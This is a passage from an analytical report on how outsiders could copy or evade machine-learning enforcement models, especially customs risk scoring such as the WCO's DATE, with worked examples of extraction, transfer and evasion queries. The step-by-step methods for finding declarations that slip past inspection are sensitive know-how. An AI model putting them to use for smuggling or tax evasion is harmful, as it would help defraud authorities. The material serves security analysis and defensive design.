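An attacker can still use counterfactuals as training data when they are inexact or the model isn't linear. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack that trains copies on both the submitted inputs and the returned counterfactuals. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker who knew only how each feature varied by itself reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries to a model of the income data. Even without that knowledge, the attack could outperform a conventional one that had eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the data's distribution. Returning several different counterfactuals per decision improved the copies further.

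Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, also requested the counterfactual of each counterfactual. Suppose an office inspects goods priced under €20 per kilogram. It explains an inspection at €5 by saying that it would have released the goods at €21. A copy trained on these two points might put the threshold at €13. If the attacker then submits €21 and learns that the office would have inspected at €19, the threshold must lie between €19 and €21. In the original tests, the second request gave better copies for the same number of queries. Khouna and colleagues later gave both attacks 3,000 queries on random forests and found no such advantage. The simpler attack reached 100% fidelity after rounding, and *DualCF* reached between 98% and 100%.

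Counterfactuals from a shortcut method usually produced better copies than the closest counterfactuals, probably because they were more varied. An office that gives merely plausible counterfactuals is therefore not necessarily safer than one that gives the closest ones.

If the boundary is curved, the closest counterfactual gives only the tangent at x'. Otto and colleagues describe how Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) combined many tangents to enclose a convex region. If a model releases everything inside a circle, eight evenly spaced tangents form an octagon with 5.5% more area than the circle, and 16 tangents reduce the excess to 1.3%. A region defined by many features would need far more tangents. The method's guarantees also don't apply to trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

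### Exact copies of trees

Khouna and colleagues designed their Tree Reconstruction Attack for models whose boundaries follow thresholds on single features. The attacker submits the centre of a region and requests the closest counterfactual inside it. Each feature that differs between the two reveals a threshold, and the attacker splits the region there. If the region contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label.

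For example, the first toy customs model flags goods priced under €20 per kilogram or weighing over 50 tonnes. Prices run from €0 to €100 and weights from 0 to 100 tonnes.

1. The model releases the centre, €50 and 50 tonnes. The closest flagged input is just over 50 tonnes, so the attacker splits the space at that weight.
2. The heavier half contains no counterfactual, so the model flags all of it.
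3. At the centre of the lighter half, €50 and 25 tonnes, the closest flagged input is just under €20, and the attacker splits there.
4. Two more queries show that neither remaining part contains a counterfactual.

Five queries give an exact copy. Even someone who already knows a model with n thresholds needs at least 2n + 1 queries to confirm it, which is also five here. In the worst case, the attack takes 2C − 1 queries, where C is the number of cells the thresholds divide the space into. That is seven in this example but about 33 trillion for the earlier ensemble with ten features and 20 thresholds on each. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that splits the space in this way can have a better worst case.

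The attack copied random forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly, with an average of 74 to 148 queries depending on the forest. The forests were trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants, with only five features, three of them yes-or-no. Having so few features limits the number of cells, however many trees the forest has, so a customs model with 20 fields could be much harder to copy. On single trees, the attack usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, but the advantage shrank for large trees with about 40 features.

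An ordinary explanation service would support this attack only if it returned exact closest counterfactuals and let users choose the region to search.

### What less revealing explanations cost the recipient

A robust counterfactual stays valid if the input shifts slightly. In the two-feature example, a safety margin of one unit moves the answer for (5, 8) from (2, 4) to (1.4, 3.2). The direction is unchanged, so the attacker still gets the right weights, but will put the boundary at 17 instead of 22 unless they know the margin and correct for it. The uncorrected copy flags some declarations that the target would release, but the target releases everything the copy releases, so a smuggler can still use the copy to find declarations that will pass.

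Otto and colleagues regard robust counterfactuals as an extra layer of privacy, because the attacker also needs each input's label. This protection seems weak, since anyone who receives an explanation normally knows the decision. The recipient has to change the input by six units instead of five, but gets advice that is more likely to work.

Adding noise to explanations does more harm to the people who receive them. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that the output hardly depends on any one training record. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Ezzeddine and colleagues applied it to counterfactuals, the resulting copies were little better than copies made without explanations. The counterfactuals remained partly useful, but a person who follows noisy advice may find that the decision stays the same. An attacker may also be able to average out the noise over repeated explanations.

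The amount and placement of the noise matter. In another experiment in the same survey, a simple change to image explanations altered the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Applying differential privacy only during training doesn't prevent copying either, because it protects the training records but not the model itself.

An office could give coarser reasons, which are easier to provide, by naming the fields that counted most and leaving out the numbers. Naming the top three of 20 fields in order conveys at most 12.7 bits, compared with 320 bits for 20 attributions of 16 bits each. That is still about as much information as a dozen labels, so coarse reasons slow extraction but don't prevent it.

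How much an explanation without numbers helps depends on what the recipient wants to do. An honest importer who learns that its declared price looked too low can send in the invoice without knowing the threshold. The explanation is less helpful to someone planning future shipments, and someone who suspects that the model treats a whole class of goods unfairly may be unable to show it without the numbers.

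## What enforcement systems reveal and how many queries they allow

The attacks described so far assume that someone can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs. An importer can submit inputs only by importing goods, and it sees only the final outcome, which depends on the model's score, the number of officers on duty and sometimes chance.

### From declaration to inspection

The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body of customs administrations, launched a research project called BACUDA in 2019 to develop data analysis tools for its members. One result was DATE, a fraud-detection model that Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) trained and tested on 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations.

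1. An importer or its broker files a declaration with the commodity code, country, quantity, weight, value and tax due.
2. The system adds features of its own. Some are ratios, such as value per kilogram. Others are risk indicators based on past offences. An importer's indicator is 1 if its past fraud rate is among the highest tenth, and 0 otherwise. Brokers, commodity codes and countries of origin have indicators too.
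3. The model calculates the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would raise. DATE first runs the declaration through 100 boosted decision trees. A neural network then weighs the leaves that the declaration reached, depending on the importer and the commodity code.
4. The office ranks the declarations, and officers inspect those at the top until they reach their limit.
5. The officers record what they found, and the office uses these results to retrain the model.

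In a test on declarations from 2017, 2.24% of which were fraudulent, inspecting the top 1% would have caught 41% of the frauds, and 93% of those inspections would have found one. Inspecting the top 10% would have caught 90% of the frauds, but four out of five inspected consignments would have been honest. Honest importers therefore collect "inspect" labels too. (The accuracy may be overstated. For the fraudulent declarations, a technical fault left the researchers with the values as corrected by officers, and not as importers had first declared them.)

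The importer doesn't see any of the numbers from the third step, and an officer can overrule the model. WCO Smart Customs Project's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a consultant's report that doesn't represent the WCO's official view, describes this human review as an important trend and adds that officers' feedback can be used to retrain models.

An importer learns nothing about a model if customs inspects everything. Nigeria inspected nearly all imports when it supplied the data for DATE. WCO (2020) reports that a pilot with live data began in March 2020 at two Nigerian ports, Tin Can and Onne. The researchers planned first to compare the model's predictions with the results of the usual inspections, then to show the predictions to officers, and finally to reduce inspections. Importers would have begun to learn about the model in that last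 phase, when some goods would have gone through uninspected because of their scores.

### A simulation with exploratory inspections

A model that learns only from the inspections it chose itself can miss new kinds of fraud. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) simulated several years of selection with data from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Each simulated office started by inspecting everything, cut the share by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%, and retrained its model weekly. In one version, the DATE model chose all the inspections. In the others, it chose 90% of them and the remaining 10% were exploratory, meaning they were chosen to learn something new. Once the office was inspecting 10% of imports, exploratory inspections covered 1% of all imports.

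The table gives the extra revenue from inspections as a share of the most that any choice of 10% of imports could have raised.

| Country | All inspections chosen by DATE | 90% DATE, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, trade patterns changed quickly and the model without exploration failed. More sophisticated methods of choosing exploratory inspections, which favoured declarations with uncertain predictions, raised the figure for T only slightly, to about 57.6%.

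In the same simulation, few importers would have had any "inspect" labels to learn from. Country T had about 133,000 importers over five years. When DATE chose every inspection, the 410,949 inspected items came from only 1,392 of them. With exploration, the items came from at most about 16,700 importers. Apart from the first few weeks, when the office was inspecting most goods, the great majority of importers would have seen only releases. One importer filed 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection caught it for the first time. Until then, it could have concluded from its own record that the model released everything.

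### Who can query which system

Customs is unusually open compared with other enforcement systems. The table describes typical arrangements, which vary between countries.

| System | Who submits inputs | What the person affected sees | Delay | Price of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs selection | Importers and brokers | Release or inspection, sometimes a channel | Minutes to days | A consignment and the duty on it |
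| Tax audit selection | Taxpayers and their advisers | A letter if selected, otherwise nothing | Months to years | A tax return, often one a year |
| Passenger screening | Travellers, through airlines and visa forms | Extra checks or none | Hours to weeks | A ticket or an application fee |
| Police or court risk scores | Police, court and probation staff | Sometimes the score, often only the decision | Minutes for staff, days or weeks for the person | Almost nothing for staff, an arrest or a court case for the person |
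| Face recognition | Police and border staff | A stop, a refused gate or nothing | Seconds | Almost nothing for staff, a walk past a camera for the person |

The public can submit inputs to the first three systems, though only as indirect queries. Of these, tax audit selection reveals the least. A taxpayer who hears nothing can't be sure the return wasn't selected until the period for opening an audit has passed, and by then the authority may have replaced the model. If the authority audits 1% of returns, each outcome reveals at most 0.08 bits on average, so a taxpayer who files once a year would need at least 12 years to learn one bit. A large tax preparation firm sees the outcomes of far more returns.

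Passengers find out sooner whether they have been selected for an extra search, but the selection may have nothing to do with the model, since staff also choose travellers at random or because of something they notice at the checkpoint.

Normally only officials and contractors can query risk scoring and face recognition systems directly. A defendant can't vary the facts behind a court's risk score, such as age and previous convictions, to see how the score changes, but a probation officer can type in an invented person and read off the score. The officer is using the kind of prediction API that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, without paying per query or having to ship goods. The same goes for an operator who uploads photographs to a face recognition system and gets back a list of candidates with similarity scores.

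Some vendors sell face recognition to the public as well as to the police, so anyone with an account can query the commercial version and receive scores. How much this reveals about the police system depends on whether the two versions use the same model. Even if they do, the police's watch list and cut-off stay hidden.

### How many declarations a copy would take

Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive retraining to copy two-class models with about 41 coefficients, which took 827 labels on average, or about 20 per coefficient. At that rate, copying a customs model with 5,000 coefficients, most of them for commodity and country codes, would take about 100,000 declarations. This is an extrapolation, since the largest two-class model in those experiments had 113 coefficients.

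The true number is probably higher, because Tramèr and colleagues could choose their inputs freely and importers can't. If the model flags 5% of declarations, each label carries at most 0.29 bits on average. The 100,000 labels then carry less than six bits per coefficient, which is enough for a rough copy at best. More complex models also have more to copy. DATE stores 16 numbers for each of 165,000 importers and 6,000 commodity codes, about 2.7 million in total.

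An authority can compare this figure with the number of declarations it receives. Country T in the simulation had 4.17 million imports in five years, or about 16,000 a week, so 100,000 declarations are more than six weeks of the country's imports. The average importer there filed about six declarations a year and would need some 16,000 years to file 100,000. A company that files 100 a week would need 19 years.

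The same calculation is much less reassuring for a partial copy. An importer with a few products from a few countries might need only 12 of the 5,000 coefficients, which would take 240 declarations at the same rate. The company that files 100 a week collects those in under three weeks. If all its goods score well below the cut-off, it sees 240 releases and can't tell the coefficients apart. But an authority that relies on the size of its model for protection should do this calculation for the part a single trader needs as well as for the whole model.

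### What random inspections do to the labels

Suppose the model flags 5% of declarations, and officers inspect all of those plus a random 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 declarations, officers inspect the 50 that the model flags and 19 of the other 950. Only 50 of these 69 inspections, or 72%, are of goods that the model flagged.

This hinders the attacker less than one would expect from the 72%, because a release still shows for certain that the model didn't flag the consignment. Taking both labels together, a declaration provides up to 0.23 bits of information instead of 0.29. If the number of declarations needed rises in proportion, it goes from 100,000 to about 126,000.

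An importer who ships the same goods repeatedly can remove most of the uncertainty about whether the model flagged them. The chance that officers randomly pick two unflagged consignments in a row is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If they inspect two identical consignments, there is about a 99% chance that the model flagged both, provided that the model didn't change between the two and that the random choices are independent.

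The mix of inspections matters more than the total. In the simulations with 10% exploration, an inspection reflected the model's choice 90% of the time. When Kim, Mai and colleagues varied the mix, the best result after 120 weeks came with 1% exploration for country M and 30% for country T. At T's rate, an inspection would have reflected the model's choice only 70% of the time.

Exploratory inspections that target uncertain cases depend on the model's score, so unlike random inspections, they don't add independent noise. If the office inspects goods that score just below its cut-off to learn about them, the cut-off looks lower to the attacker than it is. The attacker's copy would then flag some goods that score below the real cut-off.

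Officers who overrule the model make releases unreliable too. If they release one in five flagged consignments, the 1,000 declarations in the example lead to 59 inspections and 941 releases, ten of which the model had flagged. The model still did not flag 99% of the released consignments. But an importer whose goods the model always flags will get one consignment in five through, and will be wrong if it takes the first release as proof that the model does not flag those goods.

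Labels from reliable traders' shipments are especially uninformative. WCO News' *Dossier* lists a low rate of physical inspections among the benefits for Nigeria's authorised traders, which are companies that customs has checked in advance. Officers can still select their cargo at random, so when customs opens an authorised trader's container, it may well have been chosen by chance.

### Features that an importer cannot see or change

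An importer can calculate the ratios in DATE from its own declaration, but not the risk indicators, because these depend on other companies' records. An importer might move into the highest tenth only because other importers' fraud rates fell. DATE also uses indicators for combinations, such as an importer at a particular customs office, or a commodity from a particular country.

A hidden feature that stays constant does little harm to a copy that one company makes for its own use, because the feature's effect becomes part of the intercept, as with the compliance record in the earlier example. It causes trouble when it changes without warning or when several companies combine their labels. Two companies can declare identical goods on the same day and get different answers because only one has a bad record.

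Trading under a new name removes an importer's old record. Kim, Tsai and colleagues suspected that some Nigerian importers did this, because importers new to the data committed more fraud than frequent ones. The DATE model still caught 90% of the new importers' frauds when the top 5% of their declarations were inspected, compared with 74% among the most active importers, whose fraud rate was lower.

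Queries can also change the model's later results. If an importer tests a customs model with a false declaration and officers discover it, they record an offence, the importer's risk indicator may rise, and the next version of the model is trained on the case. In India, an attacker who systematically varied the product, country, port or broker could also attract attention, because the customs service has a model designed to detect importers who suddenly change these.

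### Moving cut-offs and retraining

When the cut-off moves with each day's traffic, an importer's label shows only whether the goods scored above that day's cut-off, which the importer doesn't know. Someone who files one declaration a week gets one label and one new unknown cut-off each time. They can treat the cut-off as roughly constant, but the boundary they find will be imprecise.

Several declarations filed on the same day are more useful. If officers inspect one and release another, and neither choice was random, the first probably had the higher score, whatever the cut-off was. A broker who files 50 declarations a day can build a ranking of goods from such comparisons without learning the cut-off.

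Retraining limits how long the labels stay useful. In the simulation, the model was retrained every week, so even someone who saw every declaration in country T would have collected only about 16,000 labels before it changed, less than a sixth of the 100,000. But a new version may differ little from the old one, so last month's labels can still be useful. They become outdated faster when trade shifts. For one group of products in country T, the main source country changed completely between 2015 and 2019, and labels from the early years would have been of little use for the later trade.

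Kim, Mai and colleagues expected some importers to reverse engineer the model. In one version of their method, the customs office checks what share of the available revenue the model would have found in the most recent four weeks of data. If the share falls below a set level, the office treats the model as unreliable and possibly under attack, and chooses its exploratory inspections at random. This check detects a loss of accuracy rather than the queries themselves, so an importer who only observes how customs treats its honest consignments would not trigger it.

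### Brokers, visible channels and simple rules

Customs brokers file declarations for many importers, so they can collect labels much faster than any one client. A broker that handles 1% of the imports in country T would see about 8,300 declarations a year and need about 12 years to reach 100,000. A broker with 12% of the market would need about a year. The declarations come from real trade, so collecting the labels costs the broker nothing extra and looks normal to customs.

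Pooling makes hidden features a bigger problem, but a broker can allow for them by giving each client its own unknown constant. For 100 clients this adds 100 coefficients, which take about 2,000 more declarations to estimate at the earlier rate, if each client files enough of them. The broker's own record may also be a feature. It is the same on everything the broker files, so the copy might not work for goods declared through a competitor.

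Many customs systems tell the declarant which channel a consignment has been assigned to, usually green for release, yellow for a document check, or red for a physical inspection. With three channels, a label can carry up to 1.58 bits of information instead of one. The channel often appears soon after filing, before an officer's judgement or the day's workload can affect the outcome, so it shows the system's own decision more directly. Random selections sent to the red channel still add noise, unless they have a separate code that the declarant can see.

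The calculation for 5,000 coefficients does not apply if the office uses a handful of rules. Most tax authorities still relied on rule-based methods, according to Kim, Tsai and colleagues, and ASYCUDA, a United Nations customs system used by more than 90 countries, supports simple rules for detecting fraud. Finding a threshold on one price takes about ten well-chosen labels. An importer of the affected goods may find the approximate threshold by sharing experiences with other importers.

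Making machine learning more accessible to customs offices can also make the models easier to copy. The WCO has a lighter version of DATE for offices without programmers or powerful computers. *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, cites a recall of 79.9% and a precision of 20.8% for it. The preprint's own alternative, tested on synthetic data, reached 79.0% recall and 22.0% precision. This alternative leaves out the importer's identity and history, so nearly everything it uses comes from the declaration. That makes it easier for a small office to run, but it also removes the features that an importer couldn't see.

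The code for DATE is also public, so an attacker can see what type of model to train, but not the parameters of a model trained on a particular country's data. Earlier experiments suggest that an owner gains little by hiding the model type.

### Leaks by insiders and vendors

An officer may see much more than an importer does. Kim, Tsai and colleagues designed DATE to explain its choices to inspectors, who might otherwise resist them. For each declaration, the model can provide a fraud score, a revenue estimate and the combinations of features that counted most. An officer who could enter invented declarations into a logistic regression with 5,000 coefficients and see precise scores would need only 5,000 declarations to copy it exactly. An approximate copy made from labels would take 100,000 of them. An employee with access to the model file can copy it without any queries.

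A smuggler may not need a copy of the model either. For a particular shipment, knowing whether customs has selected the container is more useful than a copy with 95% fidelity. An officer who leaks that single bit reveals the combined result of the score, the day's cut-off and any random selection, and none of the obstacles to extraction protects against this.

Information about enforcement models could also leak through outside suppliers. Some customs administrations have bought risk analysis from private companies. *Inspecting less to inspect better*, a policy paper on data mining in customs, argues that the company and the customs office must be independent of each other to avoid any hint of collusion. It also opposes hiring one company for both inspections and risk analysis. The paper discusses this as a problem of contract design and doesn't describe an actual leak.

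Developers need past inspection results, which are themselves sensitive. The WCO says Nigeria supplied a subset of five years of import data for BACUDA, with fields such as the trader's identity anonymised. Someone who obtained such records could train a model on them without sending any queries. That model would predict fraud in general and might disagree with the one in use, but it would start with more labelled declarations than most importers could ever collect.

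The WCO Smart Customs Project's report recommends limiting access to staff who need the data and keeping detailed records of how they use it. These records could show that an officer had looked up an unusual number of declarations, or one declaration without a reason. They would be less useful against an officer who remembers a rule and repeats it outside the office.

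## What a copy lets its holder do

Someone with a copy of an enforcement model can test any number of inputs on it, and the authority sees only the one they finally submit. An importer can run these tests without losing a consignment or risking an offence on their record. A researcher could use the same private tests to look for unfair treatment. The tests help an evader only if the authority's model gives the final input the same result as the copy did.

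### Why inputs that fool a copy can fool the target

An input that fools a copy, even a poor one, often fools the target too. This is called transfer. The earlier logistic regression shows one reason. Its weights are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, its intercept is −2, and the declaration (3, 0, 0) has a total of 1.6 and a score of 0.83. The fast gradient sign method, a standard way to alter inputs, moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score. A step of 0.7 gives (2.3, 0.7, −0.7), which scores 0.46 and falls below a cut-off of 0.5.

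Suppose the attacker has only a copy with weights of 0.9, −1.1 and 0.2. The weights are badly off but have the right signs, so a step of 0.7 produces the same declaration. The attacker cannot trust the copy's scores to judge how large the step should be, but can allow a margin for error. A margin doesn't help if the copy lacks a rule, like the earlier copy that ignored weight.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether images altered to fool a copy of a network would also fool the original. The original recognised handwritten digits. They had trained it through MetaMind, a commercial service that kept the network hidden and returned only labels. They had the service label 150 images and used these to train their own network, which they called a substitute. They then shifted the pixels of each image in the direction to which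 the substitute was most sensitive, had the service label the new images, and trained the substitute again. After six rounds, they used the substitute to alter 10,000 test images, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them.

A second substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a trackpad, recognised only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images altered using it fooled the target. With 800 queries, the same method made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of altered images and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. In separate tests on local models, substitutes agreed with most kinds of target on 77% to 83% of images, though less often with decision trees. A fidelity of about 80% can therefore be enough for this kind of attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the attacks to other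 pairs of model types, including decision trees and support vector machines.

These rates are historical results for digit classifiers, and the task was easier than a smuggler's. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of its range, and any of nine wrong digits counted as a success. A declaration has far fewer fields than an image has pixels, and the importer can't change all of them.

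How well attacks transfer also varies from copy to copy. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, a 2021 paper on image models, two substitutes that differed only in their random starting weights had noticeably different success rates against 100 targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relationship between how hard a copy is to fool and how well its attacks transfer. An attacker who can't test on the target has little way of knowing which copy will produce attacks that work.

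### Transfer between fraud models

Tests on fraud data are closer to the customs case. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) trained a boosted tree ensemble on 1,000 German loan applications and treated the risky ones as fraud. Standard attack software failed every time because it used a cut-off of 0.5, whereas this model rejected any application scoring above 0.192. After correcting the cut-off, the researchers could alter all 82 rightly rejected applications so that the model accepted them. This worked even when they allowed only realistic values and left four of the 20 fields unchanged, including age and credit history. In one application, changing only the current account status lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

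That 100% success rate is for attacks on the model itself, which a perfect copy would allow. The Sony researchers also tried transfer against a fraud detection system in real use. They used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them. The system gave 35 a lower risk score than the originals but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. The two results come from different datasets, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more a perfect copy would help than a substitute. The attackers in these tests also had the training data, which an importer wouldn't.

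*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher transfer rate for card payments. Its alterations cut a logistic regression's detection rate for fraud from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered payments then submitted to a random forest, 34 got through. This is weak evidence, because both models had learned from the same data and the attack changed abstract features. To protect cardholders, the dataset's publisher had converted most fields into 28 mixtures of the originals. The attack changed each mixture by about 2.2 units, and nobody knows whether a real payment could produce the resulting values.

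Even a perfect copy doesn't guarantee evasion. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), attacks with access to the target, a random forest, still left it 48.3% accurate on web addresses (down from 95.9%) and 27.5% accurate on loans (down from 64.6%).

### Evasion without extraction

An evader can also search for a safe input directly, without making a copy. Lowd and Meek described this problem in 2005. The evader has an ideal input a, which the model flags, and knows of one input that it releases. Every change has a cost, so an input x costs

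A(x) = Σ c_i × |x_i − a_i|,

where c_i is the cost of moving feature i by one unit. The evader wants a released input that costs at most 1 + ε times as much as the cheapest one, and wants to find it with few queries. Without the cost, the problem would be trivial, since the evader could submit the released input they already know. But that may describe an entirely different cargo.

Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear models by first working out the weights. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that this step is unnecessary. One of its methods applies when the flagged inputs form a convex region, meaning that any input on the straight line between two flagged inputs is also flagged.

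For example, suppose an evader faces the earlier model that flags 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 22. The evader's ideal input is (5, 8), and each unit of change in either coordinate costs 1. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around (5, 8), with corners at (5 ± C, 8) and (5, 8 ± C).

1. The evader submits the four corners for some C. If the model flags all of them, convexity means that it flags the whole diamond, so evasion must cost more than C.
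2. If the model releases a corner, evasion costs at most C, and the evader can skip the remaining corners.
3. The evader narrows the range for C by bisection. If it starts between 1 and 13, the search tries 3.6, 6.8, 5.0, 5.8 and 6.3, and ends at about (5, 1.7).

This input costs about 6.3, close to the minimum of 6.25, and takes about a dozen queries to find. The evader now knows one safe declaration but not the weights, 3 and 4.

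With 20 features, each round takes at most 40 queries. If the highest possible cost is initially 16 times the lowest, five rounds, or at most 200 queries, bring the evader within 10% of the minimum. No method can guarantee this result with fewer than 20 queries. The number of queries needed to learn the entire boundary of a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, because the region may have a huge number of faces. For linear models, evading without learning the whole boundary saves far fewer queries, since bisection already recovers the weights efficiently.

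Like Lowd and Meek's bisection, the method needs a fixed model and freely chosen inputs, which importers don't have. It also needs a convex region, which decision trees generally don't produce. If the distance from the ideal input is measured in a straight line, the search can take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues also point out that queries centred on the ideal input make the evader's intentions easier to guess.

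An authority that guards only against full copying may be guarding against the wrong attack. A limit of 10,000 queries per user could prevent anyone from copying a complex model but still allow 50 searches, of 200 queries each, for a way to get a prohibited consignment released. The authority should therefore also estimate how many queries one such search takes.

A copy is more valuable to someone who plans many different shipments, because each new cargo would otherwise need its own search. The holder can also sell the copy.

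### Adapting to a rule at a cost

When many people learn a rule, the authority has to consider how they will all respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule f, and a Contestant, who may change an input x before the Jury classifies it. In the paper's opening example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home because that number predicts success, and parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books.

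The rule returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant moves from x to whichever input x* gives the highest value of

f(x*) − c(x, x*),

where c is the cost of the move. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person moves only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision on the changed input matches the truth about the original one.

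Suppose ten importers normally attach supporting documents to their declarations, the first attaching 1, the second 2, and the last 10. Those who attach six or more are honest. An extra document costs 0.5, whether or not it is genuine.

If customs releases declarations with at least six documents, the importers with 3, 4 and 5 add enough to qualify, because it costs them at most 1.5, and customs wrongly releases three of the ten declarations. The importer with 2 would have to pay exactly 2 and adds none. If customs requires nine documents, the dishonest importer with 5 would have to pay 2 and adds none, while the honest ones with 6, 7 and 8 add what they need. Customs then makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule, but three honest importers have to pay for extra documents.

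Hardt and colleagues wanted rules of this kind because they considered secrecy "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers had misjudged how much effort adapting took.

When an authority keeps its rule secret, people who hold a copy can respond to the copy instead. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who respond to an estimate of a secret rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the rule's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

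In the example, suppose customs keeps the threshold of nine secret and importers believe it is eight. The estimate and the true rule disagree only about declarations with exactly eight documents, which one importer in ten submits. But the honest importers with six and seven documents now move up to eight, and the one who already has eight stays there. Customs inspects all three, so its error rate rises from 0 to 30%. This increase, called the price of opacity, is three times the original disagreement because importers gather at eight documents, where they wrongly think they are safe.

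Secrecy can also reduce errors. If customs uses the weaker threshold of six and importers believe it is five, the dishonest ones stop at five documents and customs inspects them all. Secrecy then lowers the error rate from 30% to 0. So secrecy can help a rule that is easy to game and harm one that already accounts for gaming. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could raise the error rate considerably and that it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who presumably had fewer known decisions to learn from.

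A real authority can't find the best rule as easily as in this example. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some kinds of cost, but prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to locally optimal rules, which only have to be better than similar rules. Under a standard assumption, no method finds them in polynomial time. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), choosing how much to disclose is also NP-hard if people may hold any beliefs about the rule. These are worst-case results, so an authority may still find a good rule for a simple model.

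The game also treats all adaptation as gaming, because accuracy is measured against the original input. Suppose the importer with five documents starts checking its suppliers to get a sixth, and becomes honest as a result. Its release would still count as a mistake, although customs wants importers to be honest. Ghalme and colleagues mention a variant by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) that suits enforcement better, because effort can change the truth as well as the features. Evidence from real cases is needed to show how taxpayers and traders actually respond to a known rule.

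### Recovering training data through a copy

Some models contain their training records, so anyone who copies the model also gets the records. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with kernel logistic regression, which compares each input with stored training examples. In the version they used, the score depends on the distance between the input and each example, so an attacker who collects enough scores can reconstruct the examples.

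Tramèr and colleagues attacked one of their own models, which stored 20 images of handwritten digits. They treated the images' pixels and the model's weights as 1,490 unknowns and solved for them using 50,000 equations. The recovered images clearly resembled the originals. A second model stored all 1,257 training images, but the attacker assumed there were only ten, and the recovered images looked like the average image of each digit. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how many records a model holds, but a low guess may blur individual records together.

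Model inversion works on models that don't store records. It searches for the input that the model assigns to a chosen class with the highest probability. In a face recogniser where each class is one person, the result can be a recognisable picture of that person. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face through a prediction API, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in their model.

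Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the inversion on their copy of the same model, which had taken 41,216 queries to make. The faces looked the same as those from the original model. The queries would take less than an hour and solving the equations took ten, compared with an estimated 16 hours for 40 separate attacks through the API. Making the copy takes the same number of queries however many faces the attacker wants, so the saving grows with the number of faces. Copying takes twice as many queries as a direct attack on one face, and about as many as direct attacks on two.

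A tax office that used a kernel model could expose parts of real tax returns in this way. Leaving out names might not protect the taxpayers, since an unusual combination of income, occupation and deductions can identify someone. A model trained on police records might store previous arrests, and even a person's presence in the data could be sensitive.

Inversion would usually reveal less about individuals. A model that sorts tax returns into "audit" and "no audit" has no separate class for each taxpayer, so inverting it would produce a typical suspicious return, which would help an evader but wouldn't show what any particular person had declared. A decision tree falls in between. It doesn't store complete records, but if one of its leaves covers only one or two people, someone who already knows their other details might learn whether an audit found fraud.

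Both of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used precise probabilities, so the danger comes mainly from officials and contractors who can see scores.

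## Enforcement models that outsiders have learned or reconstructed

For about 20 years, Italy's tax authority told small firms how much revenue its statistical models predicted for them, and promised partial protection from audits to those that declared at least that much. The authority disclosed this output on purpose, so the case did not involve theft or extraction. Economists have studied millions of the resulting tax files, which give unusually good measurements of how people behave once they know an enforcement rule. At US airports in the early 2000s, by contrast, the authority kept its profile of dangerous passengers secret, but passengers could see whether it had flagged them.

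### How Italy's sector studies worked

Italy introduced the sector studies (*Studi di Settore*) in 1998 for self-employed people and for businesses with revenues of up to about €5.2 million. The Revenue Agency and SOSE, a publicly owned analysis company, built a separate model for each business sector. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, describe the method. Analysts sorted the firms in a sector into clusters of similar ones and estimated how much output each input normally produced. A firm's presumed revenue was then a weighted sum,

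presumed revenue = B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + … + B_J X_J,

where X_j is the amount of input j that the firm reported, such as staff, materials or floor space, and B_j is the presumed productivity of that input.

If a firm declared less than its presumed revenue, the agency had legal grounds to open an assessment. A firm that declared at least that amount was exempt from audits based on the sector studies but could still be audited for other reasons.

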